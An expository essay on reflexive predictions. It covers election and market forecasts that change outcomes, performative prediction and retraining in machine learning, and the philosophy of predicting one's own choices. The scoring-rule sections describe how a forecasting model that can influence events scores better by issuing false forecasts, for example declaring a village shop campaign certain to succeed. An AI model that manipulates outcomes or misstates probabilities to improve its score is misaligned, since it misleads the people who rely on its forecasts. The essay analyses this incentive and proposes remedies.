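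Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous reaction, so it doesn't guarantee that the better-informed forecaster can make a correct public forecast. If his two announcements differ by even a penny, growers can tell the summers apart, and their reaction jumps. This example depends on growers' adjustments making the two prices exactly equal, which would be an unusual coincidence.

### Weak, strong and vicious reactions

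Harel calls it *reactivity* when people change their behaviour because they believe a prediction. He divides self-defeating reactivity into weak, strong and vicious kinds.

In a *weak* reaction, people respond predictably and aren't trying to prove the forecast wrong. For example, Buck's wheat farmers only want to avoid growing a crop that won't sell. Whether a correct forecast exists depends on how their reaction varies with the forecast, as in the elections above.

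A *strong* reaction is unpredictable, though again nobody is trying to prove the forecast wrong. Harel imagines a physicist who announces that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days. No existing technology can stop it, but the announcement spurs an engineer to invent one that does. Harel concludes that a correct public forecast is impossible in such cases, because nobody can write down how people will react. This seems to go too far, because a fixed point may exist even if the forecaster doesn't know the reaction and so can't calculate it, and he may hit it by luck. Harel acknowledges that creative people are hard to predict even without a public forecast, but he argues that an alarming forecast can provoke inventions that would otherwise have been very unlikely.

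A *vicious* reaction is intended to make the forecast false. Grunberg and Modigliani considered this case in 1954. They compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, and they thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees. He imagines growers who dislike a government-controlled wheat price and deliberately produce less than the ministry's economist predicted. They lose money that year, but the shortage discredits the economist and may persuade the minister to raise the price.

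Harel suggests that some real shortages under price caps may have come about this way. He admits that this would be difficult to verify, because firms would hide what they were doing, and that there are other explanations, such as a low price making production less profitable. Growers who want to defeat a forecast can do so only if it is precise enough. If the economist predicts a range that includes every amount they could produce, they can't prove him wrong, but the minister may not find such a wide range very useful.

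### Whether it takes people

Philosophers have disagreed about whether reflexive predictions occur only in human affairs. In 1956 Adolf Grünbaum gave the example of a computer that predicts a missile will miss its target on its present course. The computer sends the missile new instructions, and the missile hits. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from the forecast that led farmers to change their planting.

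Buck answered that the missile obeys orders, whereas the farmers act on beliefs. Grunberg (1986) also rejected the comparison in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, arguing that a fire-control system is a tool and that reacting to a public statement is fundamentally different from reacting to behaviour based on a private prediction. Buck eventually described his exchange with Grünbaum as "a polite exercise of talking past each other", and Harel agrees, because each man's definition had already determined his answer.

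Harel thinks reactivity requires agents with beliefs but isn't confined to the social sciences. For example, some decades ago many zoologists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took it off the endangered list. Harel thinks humans are the only such agents we know of, but he allows that other animals, robots or advanced AI systems could in principle qualify.

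The missile has no beliefs, but its path still depends on what the computer predicts, just as the wheat harvest depends on what the economist predicts. Neither is therefore prediction-independent.

Harel also excludes cases in which people respond to a prediction's publication and not to its content. Suppose a scholar publishes an article predicting how many articles a group of journals will publish, and that article brings the total up to the number he predicted. It would have added one to the total whatever number it contained, and whether or not anyone believed it. Like the bicycle gauge that lets out some air, it has an effect he could have allowed for, in this case by adding one.

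### How strongly people react

Harel would detect a self-defeating reaction by comparing a theory's record before people believed it with its record afterwards. He prefers this to asking what would have happened without the forecast, since nobody can observe that. But other things may also have changed between the two periods. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by showing different numbers to similar groups of people.

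Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 234 Americans. They asked participants how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and using public money to pay for election campaigns. After some unrelated questions, the researchers showed participants a random figure between 20 and 80 per cent for each policy, presented as its average support in recent polls. Participants then answered the three policy questions again.

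Raising the poll figure from 20 to 80 per cent increased participants' own support by about 8 points. This is a *bandwagon effect*, in which people move towards the side that is ahead. The increase was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for campaign funding, but only the free trade result was statistically significant. People with strong opinions moved least.

An 8-point change over a 60-point range means each extra point in the poll added about 0.14 points of support. If voters reacted this mildly to election forecasts, a forecast that was 10 points too high would raise the result by less than 1.5 points, and repeatedly correcting the forecast would converge almost immediately. However, the experiment may not be a good guide to elections, because it measured opinions about policies straight after a single exposure to a poll. Rothschild and Malhotra expect party loyalty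 to matter much more when people choose between candidates.

A working version of the study, from Stanford, also included participants who were told how likely each policy was to pass. The polls changed people's opinions, but these probabilities had no detectable effect. The published article omits this comparison, so the result is weak evidence that people ignore probabilities.

People may also misunderstand probability forecasts. Westwood and colleagues found that such forecasts lower turnout. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) reports an objection from the forecaster Nate Silver, who argued that their experiment had made people underconfident about the result, not overconfident. Matt Grossman replied that people confuse a candidate's chance of winning with her share of the vote, so a 75 per cent chance sounds like a landslide even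 to someone who mentally lowers it to 65. If so, a forecaster who publishes a probability can't predict the reaction from how people respond to polls.

Other experiments mostly point towards a bandwagon effect. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, a survey experiment on party support, found a bandwagon effect but no *underdog effect*, in which voters move towards the side that is behind. In laboratory elections run by Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, people were more likely to vote when they expected their side to have a larger lead. Polls therefore raised turnout among the expected majority and produced more landslides, whereas earlier theory had predicted that polls would do harm. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute bandwagon shifts to mental shortcuts and underdog shifts to concerns about fairness. Both shifts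 could happen in the same electorate and partly cancel out.

Forecasts can affect elections through people other than voters. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that prices in political betting markets influence donors, journalists and party leaders more than the general public. After Joe Biden debated Donald Trump in June 2024, one such market's odds that Biden would withdraw reportedly rose from about 19 per cent to about 50 per cent by the next day. But the donors and party leaders who saw those odds had also seen the debate, so the timing doesn't show how much the odds contributed to the pressure on Biden to withdraw.

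## Testing and training on outcomes that the prediction influenced

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, asks whether a bank's collapse is evidence for the theory that predicted it if the prediction caused the collapse. In the example, an economist's worthless theory implies that Smith's bank, which is sound, will soon collapse. The economist publishes the prediction, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank runs out of cash and collapses. It would be odd to trust the economist more about the next bank because of this.

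Hospitals, lenders and schools have a similar problem when they train forecasting software on records of what happened after earlier forecasts, because those forecasts may have influenced what happened.

### Defining a reflexive prediction

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that starts out false and leads people to act in ways that make it true. Roger Buck added in 1963 that people who call a prediction reflexive are tacitly distinguishing normal conditions from disturbed ones, according to Grünbaum (1963) in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*. For Smith's bank, conditions are normal if nobody publishes the prediction. Buck could then call the bank's collapse a spurious confirmation of the theory. When farmers' reactions falsify a sound wheat forecast, he could call that a spurious disconfirmation. What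 would count as normal is less clear for a weekly opinion poll that voters have always been able to read.

In 1973, George Romanos proposed that a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates or spreads it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Kopec keeps the causal idea but treats a prediction as a claim that people can express in many ways, including without words. For example, a school that puts a new pupil in the reading group for poor readers communicates a prediction about her to everyone who knows what the group is for.

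Romanos counted something as a causal factor if it was sufficient, in the circumstances, to bring about the predicted event. Kopec objects that if Smith's bank had been about to fail anyway, the announcement could have been sufficient to bring it down without affecting whether it failed. He therefore calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* only if announcing it changes it from false to true or from true to false.

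But hardly any prediction in the social sciences meets that standard, because chance usually plays some part. In Kopec's example, Jones is nine votes behind and the only ten undecided voters will each toss a coin, so Jones has 1 chance in 1,024 of winning. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, which brings out 18 extra Jones voters. The announcement raises Jones's chances to 1,023 in 1,024, but it is still not strictly sufficient for Jones to win.

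Kopec calls a prediction *weakly reflexive* if announcing it changes the probability of the predicted event. This definition covers the Jones election and includes strongly reflexive predictions as the extreme case. It also covers the scholar whose article adds one to the total it predicts, whatever number it predicts. So a prediction can be reflexive in Kopec's sense even when the outcome is prediction-independent.

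### What a successful forecast is evidence for

An observation *O* is evidence for a hypothesis *H* if *O* is more probable when *H* is true than when *H* is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong the evidence is:

P(*O* | *H*) / P(*O* | not *H*)

A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. Kopec points out that anyone who knows a forecast was announced must take the announcement into account when calculating both probabilities. Once the economist had published his forecast, Smith's bank was going to collapse whether or not the economist's theory was true. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the collapse is not evidence for or against the theory.

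The results are stranger when an announcement only changes the odds. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who choose between candidates X and Y by tossing fair coins. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If she keeps quiet, X has a 3/4 chance of winning when A votes for X, because X then loses only if B and C both choose Y. When A votes for Y, X needs both other votes and has a 1/4 chance. The ratio of these chances is 3, so a win for X is fairly good evidence for the hypothesis.

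Now suppose the analyst announces her prediction, and this makes A toss her coin first and tell the others how she will vote. If A chooses X, the others toss their coins as before, and X again has a 3/4 chance. But if A chooses Y, B and C both vote for X, who is then certain to win. The ratio is now 3/4, less than 1, so the success of the prediction is evidence *against* the hypothesis that led her to it. If she initially gave the hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent, she should lower it to about 43 per cent when X wins.

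The table compares this case with two others from Kopec and with a fourth in which the announcement determines the result, as it did for Smith's bank.

| Effect of the announcement | Chance X wins if A votes for X | Chance X wins if A votes for Y | Ratio | Probability of the hypothesis after X wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
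| B and C vote for X if A chooses Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |
| B and C vote for X if A chooses X | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 80% |
| B and C vote for X regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Each of these announcements makes X more likely to win. The analyst therefore has to know how her forecast helped to fulfil itself, not just that it did, before she can tell whether its success is weaker evidence than usual, stronger evidence, or evidence against her.

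Kopec admits that the examples are highly unrealistic. They also let the analyst observe only who won. If the analyst could ask A how A voted, the announcement would not harm the test. Similarly, an auditor could check whether Smith's bank was solvent on the morning before the forecast appeared.

### Whether this is only a statistical bias

Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, agrees with Kopec that announcing a prediction can change what its success is evidence for. But he thinks this is a technical problem rather than a deep one about method, since reflexivity is a kind of statistical bias that standard econometric methods can in principle remove.

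A researcher could make such a correction in the election where a candidate loses 0.4 points for every point by which her forecast share exceeds 50. Suppose a theory correctly implies that she would get 55 per cent if nobody published a forecast, a newspaper publishes that figure, and she gets 53. The theory seems to have missed by two points. A researcher who knows how voters react can add back the two points she lost because of the forecast, and will find that the theory was exactly right. If he thought voters reacted half as strongly, he would add back only one point and wrongly conclude that the theory was off by one point.

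So the correction requires knowing the 0.4, which researchers can't read directly from past elections. Forecasters announce higher shares for candidates who are already more popular, so those records are misleading in the same way as the records of the doctor who gave her drug mostly to mild cases. The researcher could run an experiment with randomly chosen poll figures, or perhaps use random sampling error, which sometimes gives equally popular candidates different poll numbers.

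Some tests are uninformative even when the economist knows exactly how people will react to his forecast. If publishing the forecast always destroys the bank, the collapse isn't evidence for or against his theory. He needs other evidence, such as what happened to banks when he kept his predictions about them secret.

People's reaction to a prediction may also change. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, distinguishes reflexivity from *fragility*, where causal relations are hard to predict because they hold only intermittently or briefly. Voters who shifted by 0.4 points in response to forecasts in one election may ignore forecasts in the next. A correction estimated from the first election would then add an error to forecasts for the second.

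Kopec expects researchers to build expanded models that include the effect of the announcement, so he and Cejka disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cejka seems right that reflexivity doesn't need a special logic. But building these models, though possible in principle, takes a lot of work, and it is hardest where forecasts are rare and everybody hears them.

### Models that change their own data

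Machine-learning researchers call this problem *performative prediction*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. When a model estimates a high risk that a discharged patient will soon have to come back, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return. When a model estimates a high risk that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

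If the hospital checks these models against its records, the readmission model will look wrong when good follow-up care keeps a patient at home, and the mortality model will look right when withdrawing treatment too early causes a death. If the hospital then retrains the readmission model on the same records, the model might learn that frail patients rarely come back and stop flagging them. Those patients would then lose the care that had kept them at home.

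Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized the subject mathematically in the original *Performative Prediction* paper. θ stands for a model's settings, and the *distribution map*, *D*, takes each θ to the data that would appear if someone used a model with those settings. For a lender, *D*(θ) might describe borrowers' finances and defaults after the model has influenced their interest rates and some of them have changed their finances to get better predictions from it. The model's *loss* is a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the data.

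A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. It is *performatively optimal* if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss on the data that the other model would produce. An analyst can test for stability by comparing models on the same data, *D*(θ), but to test for optimality she has to let the data change with each model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that optimality is therefore much harder to establish, because she must know how the world would respond to models that nobody has used.

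The distribution map describes the results of interventions, in Pearl's sense, that set θ. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also require the map to stay fixed, so that using the same model at different times produces the same distribution of data. Fragile reactions, in Northcott's sense, would violate that requirement.

### Retraining

When a model's predictions deteriorate, its owners usually retrain it on recent data. If the new model changes the data again, they have to retrain again. A stable model ends the cycle, because retraining it gives the same model back. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the cycle converges to a single stable model if

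εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how strongly the world reacts to the model, as the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model's settings. The other two numbers describe the loss function. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change, and γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature. The proof shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

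When the prediction is a single number and the loss is the squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. Retraining then behaves like the repeatedly corrected election forecasts, which settled when the strength of the voters' reaction was 0.4 but not when it was 1.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the theorem as an algorithmic counterpart to the fixed-point results of 1954, and one that doesn't assume anyone can make a perfect private forecast.

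When the condition fails, there may be no stable model. In an example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. This is the same problem as the box with two lights, except that the predictor can now forecast a number between 0 and 1.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the condition by letting the owner choose among several models at random. Its result concerns online algorithms, which update a model after each new observation. An algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero on any sequence of data, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the next observation.

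Farina and Perdomo prove that if someone runs such an algorithm and then chooses at random among all the models it produced, the mixture is stable. This means that, on the data the mixture produces, no single model would beat it by more than the average regret. The proof needs no assumption about how strongly or abruptly people react, because the algorithm's guarantee holds even against an opponent who chooses the worst possible response to each model.

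In the example without a stable forecast, the remedy is to train on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one. If the forecaster starts at 0 and then announces the average of all past outcomes each time, the forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. About half of the outcomes are 1, so no fixed forecast would have done better in the long run.

This success is modest, because anyone who knows the rule can tell from the exact forecast what will happen next, even though the forecaster says "about a half" every time. The mixture counts as stable because the definition compares it only with models that ignore this pattern. Still, the result explains why ordinary training methods can stabilize even when people react strongly. Farina and Perdomo extend it to several companies whose models affect the same public, such as rival navigation apps.

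### A false forecast with a better score

Kopec left open how his analysis would apply to forecasts that state a probability, but suggested that scoring rules would have to play a part. A common scoring rule is the squared loss, or Brier score. If the forecast probability is *t*, the loss is (1 − *t*)² when the event happens and *t*² when it doesn't, and a lower loss is better.

Imagine a website that publishes the chance that a campaign to save a village shop will raise enough money. People give more readily to campaigns they expect to succeed, so a forecast of *t* makes the actual chance

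*q* = 0.3 + 0.5*t*

The forecast is true if *t* = 0.3 + 0.5*t*, which gives *t* = 0.6. If the website gives many such campaigns a 60 per cent chance, 60 per cent of them succeed. Statisticians call forecasts with this property *calibrated*. The forecast is also stable, because no other number would have a lower expected loss on the data it produces. Repeated retraining moves other forecasts towards 0.6, for example from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.7.

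But 0.6 doesn't have the lowest loss once the influence of the forecast counts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, divide the expected squared loss into two parts:

(*q* − *t*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part measures how false the forecast is. The second measures how uncertain the event remains, and it is largest when the chance is 50 per cent.

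| Forecast *t* | Actual chance *q* | Loss from falsehood | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Announcing that success is certain gives the best score, 0.20, even though one in five campaigns then fails. A forecaster usually can't change how uncertain an event is, and so can improve the expected score only by being more truthful. This forecaster can also make the event more predictable, and here the gain from doing so outweighs the penalty for a false forecast. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy stated the missing assumption in 1956, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

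The false forecast may please the villagers, since it raises the shop's chances from 60 to 80 per cent. But it is bad for a supplier who trusts the website's forecast that the money is certain to arrive and so gives the shop credit.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) observes that someone who looked only at the data might wrongly conclude that a calibrated forecaster was not influencing anything. The website's records would show that 60 per cent of the campaigns it rated at 60 per cent succeeded. Only a change in the forecasts would reveal that donors had been following them.

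Anyone who knows the formula for *q* can calculate the true forecast, the best-scoring forecast and the consequences of each, so the website can do this without being isolated from its readers. Neither the formula nor an instruction to be as accurate as possible determines which forecast to publish, because "accurate" could mean truthful or having the smallest average error.

### How often truth and score come apart

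Cases like the village shop are common. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that under every such rule, a false forecast can score better than a true one when the forecast does affect the event, even if there is exactly one true forecast. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions on how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never true, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

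The gap is small when the forecast has little influence. If the website could raise the shop's chances only from 30 to 35 per cent, the true forecast would be about 31.6 per cent and the best-scoring one about 30.6. The 2020 paper proves more generally that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to the strength of the reaction.

When an outcome reacts strongly to forecasts, a forecast that matches the resulting chance can have the highest loss. Perdomo describes an event whose chance is always 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast matches the chance it produces, but a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average. That forecaster's expected loss is about 0.25, which is close to the worst possible here. Forecasting 0 makes the chance 1 per cent and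 forecasting 1 makes it 99 per cent, and the expected loss in each case is 0.01. The two best-scoring forecasts therefore lead to opposite results. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) had already shown that retraining can converge to the model with the highest loss.

### Rewarding only the truth

Changing the scoring rule can discourage false forecasts. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no events that removes the forecaster's incentive to manipulate the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecaster has limited influence over such an event, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. They also prove that this is impossible in general when there are more than two outcomes.

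Boeken and colleagues consider asking for a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of what will happen if someone takes a given action. If officials impose social distancing only when they expect many Covid-19 cases, and distancing always works, a plain forecast of many cases will be wrong because officials will impose distancing, and a forecast of few will be wrong because they won't. But "many cases without distancing, few with it" can be true whatever the officials do. This works if the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the cases.

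However, conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to cheat, because nobody observes what would have happened under the action not taken. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one option has a 50 per cent chance of success and another has 25 per cent, and the client picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster sends the client to the better option and has an expected loss of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely rates the better option at 20 per cent, and honestly rates the worse one at 25 per cent, sends the client to the worse one. His false forecast is never tested, and his expected loss is about 0.19.

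They therefore also propose penalising only the error in the forecast probability, not the uncertainty of the event. Measuring that error requires repeated cases. If 100 similar campaigns all receive a forecast of 1 and 80 of them succeed, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, minus a small correction for luck. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of zero, so an accurate forecast now gives the website its best expected score.

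That solves the problem for the village shop, which has only one true forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the forecast, any of three forecasts, 10, 60 or 90 per cent, would be true if the newspaper printed it. Under their formula, the newspaper would get the lowest squared loss by announcing that a run is certain, which is false because the chance of a run would then be nearly 95 per cent. A rule that penalises only falsehood would exclude that announcement, but it would give the three true forecasts the same perfect score. The editor would still have to choose between printing 10 per cent, after which the bank would probably survive, and 90 per cent, after which it would probably fail.

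## Whether an agent can predict its own choice while making it

The newspaper editor can't work out which of his three true forecasts to print by learning more about banks. The woman who wonders at breakfast whether she will accept a job offer that night may be in the same position. If she tends to do what she tells herself she will do, then either "I'll accept" or "I'll decline" would come true if she predicted it, and she couldn't choose between them on accuracy.

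Some philosophers think she shouldn't assign even a rough probability to accepting while she is making up her mind. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had argued for something similar in 1977, and in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* Levi thanks Spohn for pushing him towards the view.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. Under the weak thesis, someone choosing between options is never certain that she will take a particular one, or that she won't. Under the strong thesis, which Levi and Spohn defend, she assigns no probabilities to the options. For example, a woman may think she is 70 per cent likely to accept an offer before she starts weighing it, and may be certain once she has decided, but while she is deliberating she should assign no probability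 to accepting. Levi did allow her to assign probabilities to other people's choices and to her own later ones.

The gap in her probabilities would spread to other events. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. Under the strong thesis he can't have a probability for her worrying either. Rabinowicz gives a general formula for an act *A* and an event *E* that depends on it:

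P(*A*) = [P(*E*) − P(*E* | not *A*)] / [P(*E* | *A*) − P(*E* | not *A*)]

Suppose the husband thinks his wife has a 90 per cent chance of worrying if he goes to Iraq, a 10 per cent chance if he doesn't, and a 34 per cent chance overall. These three figures imply a 30 per cent chance that he will choose Iraq, so he would have to give up one of them to obey the strong thesis.

Hájek also imagines someone who knows a great deal about an unnamed person's decision and forms a probability for what that person will do. She then discovers that she is that person. It would be odd if this extra information wiped out her probability.

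### What a bet on coffee measures

The main argument for the strong thesis is about betting. Many philosophers measure a probability by the bets someone would accept. A woman who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely should pay anything up to 7 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains, and should sell it for anything over 7.

Now suppose someone offers her a ticket on her own next drink. She prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit, and the ticket pays 10 units if she drinks coffee. If she buys it for 8 and drinks coffee, she makes 2 on the ticket and loses 1 by missing her tea, so she ends up 1 unit better off than if she had drunk tea and bought no ticket. She gains this way at any price below 9. She would also sell such a ticket at any price above zero, because she could keep the money and drink tea.

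| Ticket | She buys below | She sells above |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 if it rains | 7 | 7 |
| Pays 2 if she drinks coffee | 1 | 0 |
| Pays 10 if she drinks coffee | 9 | 0 |
| Pays 100 if she drinks coffee | 99 | 0 |
| Pays 10 if she drinks tea | 10 | 1 |

Her buying and selling prices for the rain bet are the same and reflect how likely she thinks rain is, but her prices for the coffee bet are far apart. At a price of 5, she would gladly buy or sell the 10-unit coffee ticket. Her buying price also rises from half the prize to 99 per cent of it as the prize grows, though she likes coffee no better. Spohn argued that her willingness to bet depends on how much she would gain, not on the odds. The coffee prices measure her control over what she drinks, since she can make either side of the bet win.

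If having a probability just means being willing to bet at certain odds, she has no probability for coffee, and the strong thesis follows. But the argument has two doubtful premises.

The price of 9 assumes she is certain to drink coffee once she holds the ticket. Rabinowicz points out that this requires her to be certain of her own rationality, which conflicts with the weak thesis, so Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would rest on denying the weak one. If she instead thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will make tea out of habit and lose the bet, the ticket is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. Its price then depends partly on her control and partly on her belief about what she will do.

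The other premise is that a probability is a betting rate. Rabinowicz repairs Spohn's argument so that it no longer depends on certainty. Offering her the ticket makes coffee more likely, so we can't infer from her response how likely she thought coffee was before the offer. But a large bet on whether she will run a marathon next year would also make her more likely to run it. By the repaired argument, she would then have to give up her probabilities for next year's actions too, which Levi didn't want.

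Hájek gives an example that involves no choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he held a ticket that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, and he imagines himself still awake at 5 a.m. The bet changes the confidence it is meant to measure, but he was already confident before anyone offered it. Rabinowicz and Hájek both conclude that probabilities are not betting rates, and they seem to be right.

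Rabinowicz describes a bet that would not influence the choice. The woman agrees to trade the 10-unit coffee ticket at a fixed price without knowing whether she will be the buyer or the seller. If she thinks coffee is 20 per cent likely, a price of 2 gives her an expected gain of zero on either side. She would expect to lose 1 as the buyer at a price of 3, or as the seller at a price of 1. If she guards against the worse case, she will accept only a price of 2, which matches her probability. As long as she has no idea which side she will be on, the deal gives her no motive to choose either drink. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain, so the bet isn't a practical way to measure probabilities.

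### Principles of choice with nothing to exclude

Levi also used bets, but he reached the strong thesis by a different argument. The woman would pay almost the full 10 for the tea ticket, so by the betting test she is certain that she will take tea and not coffee. Levi held that an option isn't available to someone who is certain she won't take it. Tea is then her only available option, so the principle that she should choose the best available option excludes nothing. He thought people need such principles to check their own decisions, so he gave up the probabilities for the woman's own choices.

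Rabinowicz objects that paying the high price for the tea ticket makes sense only in combination with drinking tea. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, the woman shouldn't pay nearly 10 for the ticket if she has any doubt that she will drink the tea.

Hájek disputes other steps. A rational person can doubt her own rationality, and the evidence may even require it. She can also be certain that she will choose the best option before working out which one it is. And a diner who is certain that he won't order a shot of petrol may still be able to order it. This seems decisive against Levi's use of "available". The diner is certain he won't order petrol because it is the worst thing on the menu, so the principle does exclude something.

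### Ramsey's ultimate contingency

In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". He meant that a person's present choice has no bearing on the past from her own point of view as she decides, although other people may treat it as evidence about the past.

In *The practical arrow*, Price illustrates this with doughnuts. If people who grew up in Berlin tend to choose a particular kind, an onlooker who sees a woman choose it has evidence that she grew up there. But it makes no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she grew up. Choosing it for that reason would break the usual link between the choice and a Berlin childhood, just as pushing a barometer's needle breaks its link with the weather.

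Price has also claimed that an agent, from her own point of view, has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she has the same evidence as onlookers, such as what she and people like her have chosen before. She may also notice a slight inclination towards one option that nobody else can detect. He draws on the philosopher James Joyce, who argued that an agent's will produces its own evidence, which overrides the evidence onlookers rely on. Price argued that because an agent has special authority over her actions, any merely predictive claim she makes about them is unjustified. Hájek thinks this authority supports the opposite conclusion, because someone with better evidence has more right to assign a probability.

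Hájek is right that the woman with the job offer has evidence about what she will choose. But the kind Joyce describes comes from her own will, and she has little of it until she starts to decide, so at breakfast she has to rely mainly on her record, as her friends do.

Ramsey's remark still works as advice on comparing options. When the woman in the bakery asks what would follow from eating the doughnut, she should ignore whatever her choice might reveal about its own causes, much as Pearl deletes the equation for a variable that someone sets directly. She treats her choice as exogenous for that calculation, but she doesn't have to believe that it has no causes or that nobody could estimate its probability.

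In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend what they consider a valid core of the thesis and attribute some of the dispute to terminology. In a related paper, they connect the thesis to the "transparency" of thinking about one's own mind. Someone asked whether she believes it is raining will normally look out of the window, not examine her beliefs. Likewise, someone asked whether she will have tea normally thinks about tea. This describes well how people usually answer, but it doesn't show that she would be wrong to answer from her record.

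### Whether the probability is any use

Spohn argued more simply that nobody needs probabilities for her present options, because she will choose the one she likes best, however likely it is. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* supports this with the example of someone lying in bed who judges that she will probably stay there. She can't sensibly treat that judgment as a reason to get up, because if it persuaded her, she would no longer be likely to stay in bed and the reason would disappear. Nor can she treat it as a reason to stay, since it is up to her whether to overturn the prediction.

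Rabinowicz answers that a useless probability would still be harmless, so the agent wouldn't need to discard it. It might also save effort, because she could spend less time on unattractive options she is unlikely to choose.

An agent's prediction of its own choice can matter more when someone else has also predicted that choice. In a standard puzzle called Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death will look for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death has picked the city using a very reliable prediction of where he will go. If *p* is the man's probability of going to Aleppo, and he trusts the prediction completely, then his chance of surviving is 1 − *p* in Aleppo and *p* in Damascus. The more likely he thinks he is to go to one city, the better his chance of surviving in the other.

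The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as repeatedly revising such probabilities, raising them for options that look better than the agent's current mixture. A man who made small enough revisions would settle at one half, where neither city looks better. This is a fixed point like those of the election forecasts, except that the forecaster and the voter are the same person. So Spohn's argument works for tea and coffee, whose value doesn't depend on what anyone predicted, but not for every choice.

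### Planning around a later choice

The woman in bed is choosing now, and White points out that Spohn and Levi's argument doesn't apply to a choice she will make later. In his example, someone is deciding whether to phone her mother on Mother's Day. It would be best to phone and be kind, but she knows from past calls that she is likely to say something cruel. She is predicting what she will say once her mother answers, while deciding whether to dial.

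Suppose a kind call is worth 10, a cruel one is worth −20 and not calling is worth 0. If she maximises expected value, she should phone only if she is more than two-thirds likely to be kind. A man who has given up smoking can reason the same way when he decides not to keep cigarettes in the house because he would probably relapse. He doesn't have to regard a relapse as outside his control.

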